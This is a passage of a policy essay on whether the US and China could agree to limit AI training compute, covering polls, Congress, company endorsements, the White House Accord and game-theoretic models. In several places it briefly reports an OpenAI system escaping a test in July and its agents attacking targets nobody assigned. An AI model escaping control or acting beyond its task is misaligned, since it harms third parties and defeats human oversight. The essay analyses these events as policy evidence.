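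Voters who can't assign blame accurately may also blame the wrong person. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that American voters punish incumbents even for droughts and floods. If so, a president who signed a compute agreement just before an unrelated recession might lose office, and the opposition would readily blame the agreement. Voters' confusion protects a president from blame for a treaty's slow, invisible harms, but offers little protection if the stock market falls in the week of the signing.

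The conclusion about symbolic measures depends on what politicians believe about voters, whether or not the belief is correct. For *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters have little electoral reason to recommend a demanding limit, and good reason to recommend a symbolic measure that shows concern.

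Low salience doesn't rule out serious policy. Governments do many things that few voters would name as the country's most important problem, and a president who was privately alarmed about AI could open talks with Beijing without waiting for public demand. But AI companies would certainly be paying attention even if voters weren't, and if they objected, the president would have little popular backing. Low salience also makes it easy for a politician who doesn't want a binding limit to avoid one.

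### How a shock can open a brief chance

The sceptic's commenter allowed that voters might move after a shock, such as widespread job losses or an accident that served as a warning. The standard account of how this works is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the top of the federal government's agenda. It describes three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems that officials have noticed; proposals, which specialists often develop for years before anyone wants them; and politics, including elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests.

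Major change becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. A disaster or a change of government opens what Kingdon calls a "policy window", and someone with a proposal ready presents it as the solution. The window usually closes soon, because public attention moves on, the officials who cared leave their jobs, or the government takes some action and officials believe the problem has been dealt with. Kingdon also thought that a crisis seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself. It has more effect when it confirms a worry people already had, or when several similar events follow one another.

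On this account, broad but shallow dislike of AI seems more useful for an agreement than it does in Gallup's table. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so a shock would only need to make them care more about it for a while. How much voters care in a quiet month is therefore a poor guide to how much they would care after a disaster.

Proposals for limiting compute are also further along than those for many other problems, since MIRI has already drafted a full treaty. However, a window of a few months might be enough to pass a domestic law or begin talks, but hardly enough for two rival governments to negotiate inspections of each other's data centres. Advocates would do better to use a window for steps that will stay in effect after it closes, such as funding inspectors or requiring companies to register their chips.

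On Kingdon's account, symbolic measures can do harm by using up the attention that a stronger measure needs. If Congress responded to an AI accident with rules on data-centre water use, for example, many members would feel that they had acted.

### The second half of 2026 as a test

Two events in 2026 came close to the kind of shock Kingdon describes. The first was the OpenAI system's escape in July, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. That same month, several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

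If such shocks change public opinion, AP-NORC's late-September poll should show some sign of it. Several earlier polls provide a baseline. In early 2026, Fox News found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a May YouGov poll (2026) put similar questions to samples of all adults.

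| Date (2026) | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the year | Fox News | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Support for slowing AI down was already high before the shocks, and they don't seem to have raised it much. The pollsters worded their questions and drew their samples differently, so the table can't rule out a modest rise or fall. Pew's figure includes the 16% of people who said they weren't sure. Without them, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

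The gap between the parties may have changed more. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Republicans may have been following Trump, who opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Some of the change in the gap could also come from comparing two pollsters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a September poll, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

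If the gap really is widening, a treaty is less likely. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, which neither party is likely to hold, so more attention to AI would help advocates only if it didn't also make AI a partisan issue. Neither party yet had a clear advantage on AI in AP-NORC's poll, where 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

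Salience barely moved. Gallup's technology category rose from under half a percent in July to 1% in August, which would be a handful of people in a sample of a thousand. It was still 1% in September and October, after Coxon's resignation and the surge of attention. The surge may have been concentrated among people who already followed the subject, or it may have raised concern about AI without putting it ahead of every other issue.

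The midterms on 3 November gave much the same picture. Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Hartig found in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) that clear majorities in both parties also considered the future of democracy very important to their vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. AI did feature in some major races, but through arguments about data centres (Ortutay and Sanders), as the sceptic would have predicted.

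In the midterms, though, AI had to compete with a war and high prices for voters' attention, so a similar shock in a calmer year might have mattered more. Many voters who cared about AI trusted neither party on the issue, so they had no obvious way to show their concern. Neither shock had visibly hurt ordinary people, either. The results are good evidence that a frightening incident and a prominent resignation are not enough to make AI a leading issue, but much weaker evidence about how voters would respond to a disaster with many victims.

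Two weeks after the vote, a run of technology outages included a nationwide grounding of flights. The government and the affected companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to the Associated Press. Even so, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks, 27% of them very worried. This worry could help the joint promise on cyberattacks that MIRI suggests as a first step. It would less obviously help a cap on training compute, because a government can respond to cyberattacks by spending more on defence.

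The election may do more than either shock did to create an opportunity for an agreement. Democrats, whose voters are more worried about AI, won control of Congress. They can hold hearings and write bills once the new Congress meets in January 2027, but negotiating with Beijing remains up to a president who opposes slowing AI development.

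## Political support inside governments and companies

Even if every American voter wanted a limit on training compute, a president would still have to negotiate the agreement. Political scientists call anyone who must consent to a change a "veto player", a term George Tsebelis made standard in *Veto Players* (2002). Every veto player must consent to an agreement, unless the others can lawfully overrule those who refuse.

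American law provides a way to overrule almost anyone who opposes an agreement, except the president. Congress can override a president's veto of a bill with two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all of them vote, but neither Congress nor the courts can make a president negotiate with China. Voters can replace an unwilling president, but the next one doesn't take office until January 2029.

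### What a president can promise without Congress

The United States can make an international commitment in several legal forms. They differ in whose consent they need and whom they bind.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint statement | The president | Nobody, legally |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | The president | The US government towards China; companies only where existing law already lets the president give them orders |
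| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of each house | The US government, and companies through the statute that approves it |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The US government; companies usually only after Congress passes a further law |
| Ordinary statute | A majority of each house and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Companies in the United States, but not China |

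In practice, a statute usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, because that is how many it takes to end debate. A treaty needs only seven more and doesn't go through the House. But a compute treaty would probably need the House anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty doesn't become enforceable domestic law unless its own terms make it so or Congress passes a statute to carry it out. The Court also held that the president can't use an order in place of that statute.

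Domestic political support matters more for a limit on AI compute than it did for limits on nuclear missiles, because private companies train the frontier models. The US government owned the missiles that American presidents agreed with Moscow to limit. A president who signed a compute limit would be making a promise about what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will do, and would need the legal power to stop them from exceeding it.

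U.S. presidents already have some power over AI training runs. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The same law probably would not let a president forbid a run, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would surely sue.

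Because the US military uses AI, senators who opposed a compute agreement could also argue that the president had no power to make it alone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a large AI model counts as an armament, but in May 2026 the Department of Defense made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks.

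A president could set up a hotline with China without Congress, but would almost certainly need Congress for a binding cap on training compute. Congress could also act first by passing a cap that takes effect only once the president certifies that China has adopted an equivalent one. The president would still have to negotiate, but China would have less reason to doubt that the United States could keep its side of the agreement.

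### Who decides in Beijing

China has fewer veto players, though the procedure set out in its laws looks fairly similar. The Law on Foreign Relations, in force since July 2023, puts foreign policy under the leadership of the Communist Party and gives a "central leading body" the job of making and coordinating it. That body is the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Under China's constitution, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ratification for political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, among others, so a compute treaty would very likely need it.

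The Standing Committee has about 170 members and almost never refuses what the party leadership sends it. Xi's consent is therefore necessary and probably close to sufficient. His government could also bind companies more easily. Since 2023 Chinese regulators have required developers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They could presumably add a rule on training without waiting for a legislature. Ministries, the armed forces and provinces that have invested in data centres might still delay implementation.

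Feasibility is hard to judge because so little of the debate inside governments and companies happens in public. Outsiders can read draft bills and count sponsors in Washington, but in Beijing they have to rely mostly on official statements, which contain no support for limiting training compute. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for international cooperation on safety, but also for building more computing infrastructure.

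After American calls in September 2026 for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was warmer, telling a defence conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. But Cui no longer holds the post, and the dialogue he proposed is far less than a limit on training compute.

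Some Chinese scholars regard the American proposals as partly a sales pitch. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, three days before it called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone could verify such a pause or apply it to thousands of start-ups and university laboratories. It isn't a statement of government policy, but if Chinese officials share these views, an American company's endorsement may do little to persuade them.

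### The petition and the September calls

The companies have been much more outspoken than either government. In its June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, with verification. That is close to a compute agreement, but Anthropic didn't commit to doing anything if the others refused. OpenAI had been less enthusiastic two days earlier, arguing that elected governments rather than any single company should set the pace of AI development.

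In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its system had escaped from a test, employees of the frontier companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They believe that no company or country can safely slow down alone and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

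The 2026 petition doesn't ask for a limit. Somebody who thought AI should go at full speed until 2030 could sign it because a way to slow it down might be useful later. Its signatories are far more influential than those of the 2023 open letter, but its request is far weaker. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to halt their largest training runs for six months. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the letter came from outside the leading companies and failed.

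Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. OpenAI said in its statement that AI might at some future point speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the petition was not entirely an independent effort by employees. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had gone further two weeks before, proposing an American-led international body that could make the whole industry slow down if necessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came out against the petition on the day his chief scientist's signature became public, and called doom-mongering and centralised control the greater danger.

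Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown on the weekend of 12 September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei gave the most detail. He wrote in an essay that he hoped the leading companies would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from democratic governments, and that the United States would then seek some form of coordination with China. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. In his November essay, he listed speed limits on self-improving AI and the pacing of the frontier among five principles for American legislation.

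A speed limit could be a cap on training compute that rises each year, or it could restrict something else, such as how much research AI systems may do unsupervised. Amodei's proposals would therefore support an agreement like Plan A's but not MIRI's. Altman welcomed federal safety standards, but his most concrete commitment was smaller. ABC News reported that he said OpenAI would copy Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with badges and company laptops. Such evaluators could help check compliance with a limit if one existed.

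### How much a conditional endorsement proves

All of these endorsements depend on rivals acting too, so they require nothing until rivals do. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its June report. The releases illustrate how little its endorsement constrained the company in the meantime. The Fudan analysis treats them as a sign that Anthropic didn't mean what it said, which is a little unfair, since the company had never offered to stop alone.

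Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing ahead whatever its rivals do. In an assurance game, each company would rather slow down if the others do, and races only because it doesn't trust them to. The petition's wording fits both. A trustworthy way of checking on each other might be enough to get companies in an assurance game to slow down, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would need penalties as well.

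A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want an enforced limit and still be the first to break a voluntary one, so cheating on a voluntary slowdown wouldn't prove that its support for a law had been fake. The best evidence of sincerity is therefore support for rules that would punish the company itself. By that standard, Amodei's call for legislation with speed limits is better evidence than any signature on the petition.

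What a company has given up is better evidence that it would accept a binding limit than its public endorsement of one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would accept a limit. A willing company has a 90% chance of endorsing the idea in public, and an unwilling one has a 60% chance, because endorsement requires no sacrifice and looks responsible. If the company endorses the idea, the observer should raise the estimate only to 39%. If the company then gives up something valuable, which half of willing companies but only one in twenty unwilling ones would do, the estimate should rise to 87%.

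Anthropic and OpenAI have both made sacrifices, which makes it more believable that they would accept losses for safety. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI paused its own model training after the July escape, according to Altman, and said in September that it was holding off on a stock-market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. None of these sacrifices was a lasting limit on training, though, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the companies would accept one.

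Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", has accused Anthropic of using talk of danger to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead. If they are right, those motives may be bad for the public, but they don't clearly make an agreement less feasible, because a company that would profit from an agreement has a reason to keep supporting it after public attention fades.

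The larger danger is that self-interested companies would support the wrong agreement. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few firms would write the rules for everybody. The strength of his objection depends on the rule. He has a good case against audits and licences, because they have fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a small one may not be able to. A compute cap set above today's largest training runs would instead favour smaller companies, because it would hold back only the leaders while everyone else caught up.

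A cap below today's largest training runs would favor the companies that have already exceeded it, unless it also applied to existing models. With a limit of 10^26 operations, for example, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which took almost ten times that, but Cohere could not legally use as much compute to train a competitor. This makes Gomez's objection a political problem too, because every company that had not already exceeded the limit would have good reason to lobby against it. Public officials could reduce this opposition by setting the limit themselves and giving smaller companies and independent researchers a say.

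### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States in AI, and has repeatedly said that the country that leads "wins". An agreement that bound China equally would address the concern about being overtaken, since it would slow both countries at once, but it wouldn't satisfy a president who wants the United States to be ahead. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, which gives any president another reason to hesitate.

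Xi has sounded more cautious about AI than Trump. Trump has often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said at their September summit in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). But Xi's statement is compatible with almost any policy, including training ever larger models that the Communist Party controls.

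The two leaders had already met in Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the meeting helped the two countries approach AI questions more pragmatically. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries met in New York before the Washington summit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

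The summit produced an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced it, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave November as the date of the next round. This was a real step because each side now has an agreed way to reach the other if an AI system does something alarming. But it is about as easy a step as two governments can take, since it doesn't require companies to change what they do, inspectors to enter buildings, or Congress to vote. A limit on compute is meant to prevent some of the incidents that the channel is meant to handle.

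Just before the summit, Samm Sacks, a specialist on China's technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but also unnecessary. In her view, the two leaders only had to make political room for later work by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The hotline was a success by that standard, which doesn't require either leader to want a limit.

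CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is liable to mislead people, because the White House uses the term for AI that already exists, not only for the far stronger systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement is broader than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI systems, so either country could keep to it while training models of any size, and it gives neither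 side a way to check on the other. It does suggest that Trump and Xi are willing to discuss military AI, which they would have to do to reach a compute agreement that covered the armed forces.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should adopt:

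1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, including any attempt to hack other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor who checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

None of these layers limits training compute. A company could comply fully with the Accord and still train a model ten times the size of Astra. Zuckerberg's signature suggests that the Accord demands little on this point, since he had opposed a petition that asked only for tools to slow AI down.

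The Accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Its text leaves open that the government might one day turn the measures into law. As a follow-up, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor already examining how a company trains its models could also count the training operations, so the Accord may leave some people and practices in place that would be useful for a compute limit.

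The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on smaller training runs, they would risk breaking American antitrust law, which restricts competitors from jointly limiting what they produce, and Trump's signature wouldn't protect them. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is probably right about sharing test methods, but this is much less certain for an agreement to hold back products. A private limit would therefore be safest with an exemption from Congress, which veto players in Washington could block.

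### Three proposals in Congress

Congress was slow to act in 2026. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Alarm about AI had some effect on what members were willing to propose. By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, though none is law.

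All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ a good deal in other ways, including how useful they would be for limiting compute.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals. It grew out of a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that first version would have required developers to publish information, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. It also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules. The revised version, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider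 this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration began acting as gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed in April that one of its models could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. That response is some of the best evidence that the administration will restrain AI companies when it sees a concrete danger, whatever Trump says about regulation.

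But a company that wasn't allowed to release a model might still be free to train it and use it internally, perhaps for AI research. Many people who want a compute limit fear that use, so approval before release would be a poor substitute for approval before training.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to a limit. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A regulator with that power could plausibly cap training compute, and an American negotiator could then offer Beijing a restriction that the United States had the legal means to impose. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it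 in early 2027, they would begin only in the second half of 2028, during the next presidential campaign.

Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but they will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes in both houses to override his veto.

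## Whether the United States and China could both prefer a deal

Even if all of Congress supported an agreement, a US president would still need China's government to want it. Neither government is likely to sign a limit on training compute unless it expects to do better under the limit than if both countries kept racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when both governments would expect this.

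Suppose each government can either slow down or race. From its own point of view there are four possible outcomes, which it can rank from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Three rankings matter most here:

| Game | Both slow | Both race | Race alone | Slow alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

### What each game requires

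Slowing alone comes last in all three games, so a government in any of them would refuse limits that its rival ignored.

The assurance game, which may describe the AI companies, is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them could run off after a hare. A government in this game gets 3 instead of 4 if it cheats on a partner who complies, so it races only if it expects the other to race. Assurance that the other side will slow is therefore enough for a deal. If these ranks are treated as amounts, slowing is the better choice whenever the other side is more likely than not to slow.

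In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. As with the companies, a deal needs more than assurance. It needs verification, so that each side can detect cheating, and penalties that make racing alone worth less than slowing together. Penalties that large in effect turn the game into a stag hunt.

A government with deadlock preferences would rather have both countries race than have both slow down. If both governments have these preferences, neither would want an agreement to slow down unless the payoffs changed. Even perfect verification would not help, because it could only confirm that both sides were complying.

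The two governments may also rank the possible outcomes differently. If Beijing's preferences fit a stag hunt and Washington's fit deadlock, there will be no deal, however much Beijing wants one. If Washington's preferences fit a prisoner's dilemma instead, a deal is possible, but Beijing will want it to include penalties for violations.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game a government thinks it is in. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing if the risks became intolerable. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. That worry makes sense in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but China's choice would hardly matter in deadlock, because the United States would want to race either way. His answer is therefore weak evidence that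 he, at least, doesn't think the two countries are in deadlock.

### How belief about the danger changes the game

Which game a government is in depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that, if nothing goes wrong, racing alone is worth 100 to a government, both racing is worth 70, both slowing 60 and slowing alone 20. Suppose also that if anyone races, there is some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking changes as the government's estimate of the risk rises:

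| Believed risk of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Both slow | Slow alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95 | 66.5 | 60 | 19 | Deadlock |
| 25% | 75 | 52.5 | 60 | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 60 | 10 | Stag hunt |

With these numbers, deadlock ends when the government puts the risk above about 14%, and the stag hunt begins at 40%. The technology for inspecting data centres is the same in every row, so evidence of danger can make an agreement feasible without any advance in verification. Enough evidence would also reduce how much verification the agreement needs, because a government in a stag hunt doesn't want to cheat. Reassuring evidence would have the opposite effect.

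For evidence of danger to make both countries prefer a deal, it has to concern a danger they share. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that after the company revealed its flaw-finding model, Mythos Preview, in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The analyst feared American power, which is a reason to race harder. The escape of OpenAI's system in July was a better argument for a deal, because its agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, and the same could happen to a Chinese developer.

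Chinese experts show some signs of taking the shared danger seriously. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were sceptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them, even while officials pushed back. Scepticism fits a prisoner's dilemma better than deadlock. But most of these people would not be the ones deciding whether China accepts a deal.

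### What the games leave out

Neither government has a single set of preferences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two camps competing to influence American policy. Anthropic and many hawks on China think that AI capable of building its own successors without human help could give the first country to get it a decisive lead. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, has treated such AI as another step in normal development. For someone who agrees with Huang, there is little reason for a joint slowdown, and the game is probably deadlock. The hawks see more danger in such AI and more to gain from getting it first. The game the United States is playing may therefore change with the president's choice of adviser.

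The hawks' position also shows why alarm about AI doesn't always make a deal more likely. The belief that AI will soon improve itself makes racing look more dangerous, but it also makes winning look more valuable, so a government could become more alarmed and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Ranks also don't show how strongly a government prefers one outcome to another. In the 50% row above, a government should slow down only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will too, whereas the simple ranks implied a threshold of 50%. Two governments in a stag hunt could therefore both want a deal and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

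The value of a deal to the United States and China also depends on other countries. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is outside both countries, a larger share than China's. If the United States and China slowed while another country raced, each would benefit less from slowing. They would have to bring other countries into the deal or deny them chips. They could deny chips more easily together than either could alone, but they would also need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the key suppliers are.

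### Terms that would keep China second

The value of "both slow" to each country depends on the terms. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the largest American training run takes 10^27 operations and the largest Chinese run takes 2 × 10^26. A freeze would preserve this fivefold American lead for as long as the freeze lasted. So would a deal under which both countries doubled their largest run every year. A common ceiling of 10^27 would let China catch up once it had enough chips.

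Even if both countries accepted the same limit on training compute, the United States would have far more chips for running models. If American controls don't tighten further, Rhodium Group expects the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 to be six or seven times what Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. So China could match the best American model and still be able to run far fewer copies of its own.

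In the example above, suppose a freeze is worth only 40 to China, compared with 60 for slowing on equal terms. China would then prefer the freeze to a mutual race only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 43%, compared with 14% for slowing on equal terms. A Chinese leader who thought the risk was 25% would accept equal terms but refuse the freeze. An American negotiator might wrongly conclude from the refusal that China didn't take the danger seriously.

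If AI decides wars, permanent second place could be very bad for China. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in Lawfare that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. Chinese officials also have a historical reason for caution. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start working together on nuclear risks. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

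Chinese critics can easily find evidence that Americans want to preserve the current order in AI, with the United States ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that the American camps for and against a slowdown both aimed to contain China. State media have an interest in making that claim, but Amodei's essay gives it some support. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who suggested agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

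But equal terms would cost the United States its lead, and some critics in Washington doubt that they would be equal in practice. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, argued that China takes the benefits of trade agreements but uses its national power to block enforcement against itself, while its partners enforce treaties as law. On that view, a ceiling worded identically for both countries would bind only the United States. China could accept stricter inspections to answer this objection, and the United States could let China catch up to the ceiling by an agreed date. Whether any terms would satisfy both countries depends on how much each fears a race.

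### Goldstein and Salib: a threat to get both to slow

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China, which means choking off something China needs, most obviously computing power. Under their proposal, China could avoid being throttled by agreeing to slow down alongside the United States.

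This route is more coercive than the one the pair favoured before. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that the rational American response to China's progress was collaboration. They still want the two countries to end up cooperating.

Such a threat works by making a race less attractive to China. If throttling cut the value of a mutual race from 70 to 45 in the example above, a Chinese leader who put the risk at 25% would value racing at about 34. Slowing on equal terms, at 60, would be far better, and even the freeze would now be slightly better than racing. That makes the freeze a danger to the proposal, because a negotiator with that much leverage may be tempted to demand it, and China might accept it only while it was weak and then withdraw.

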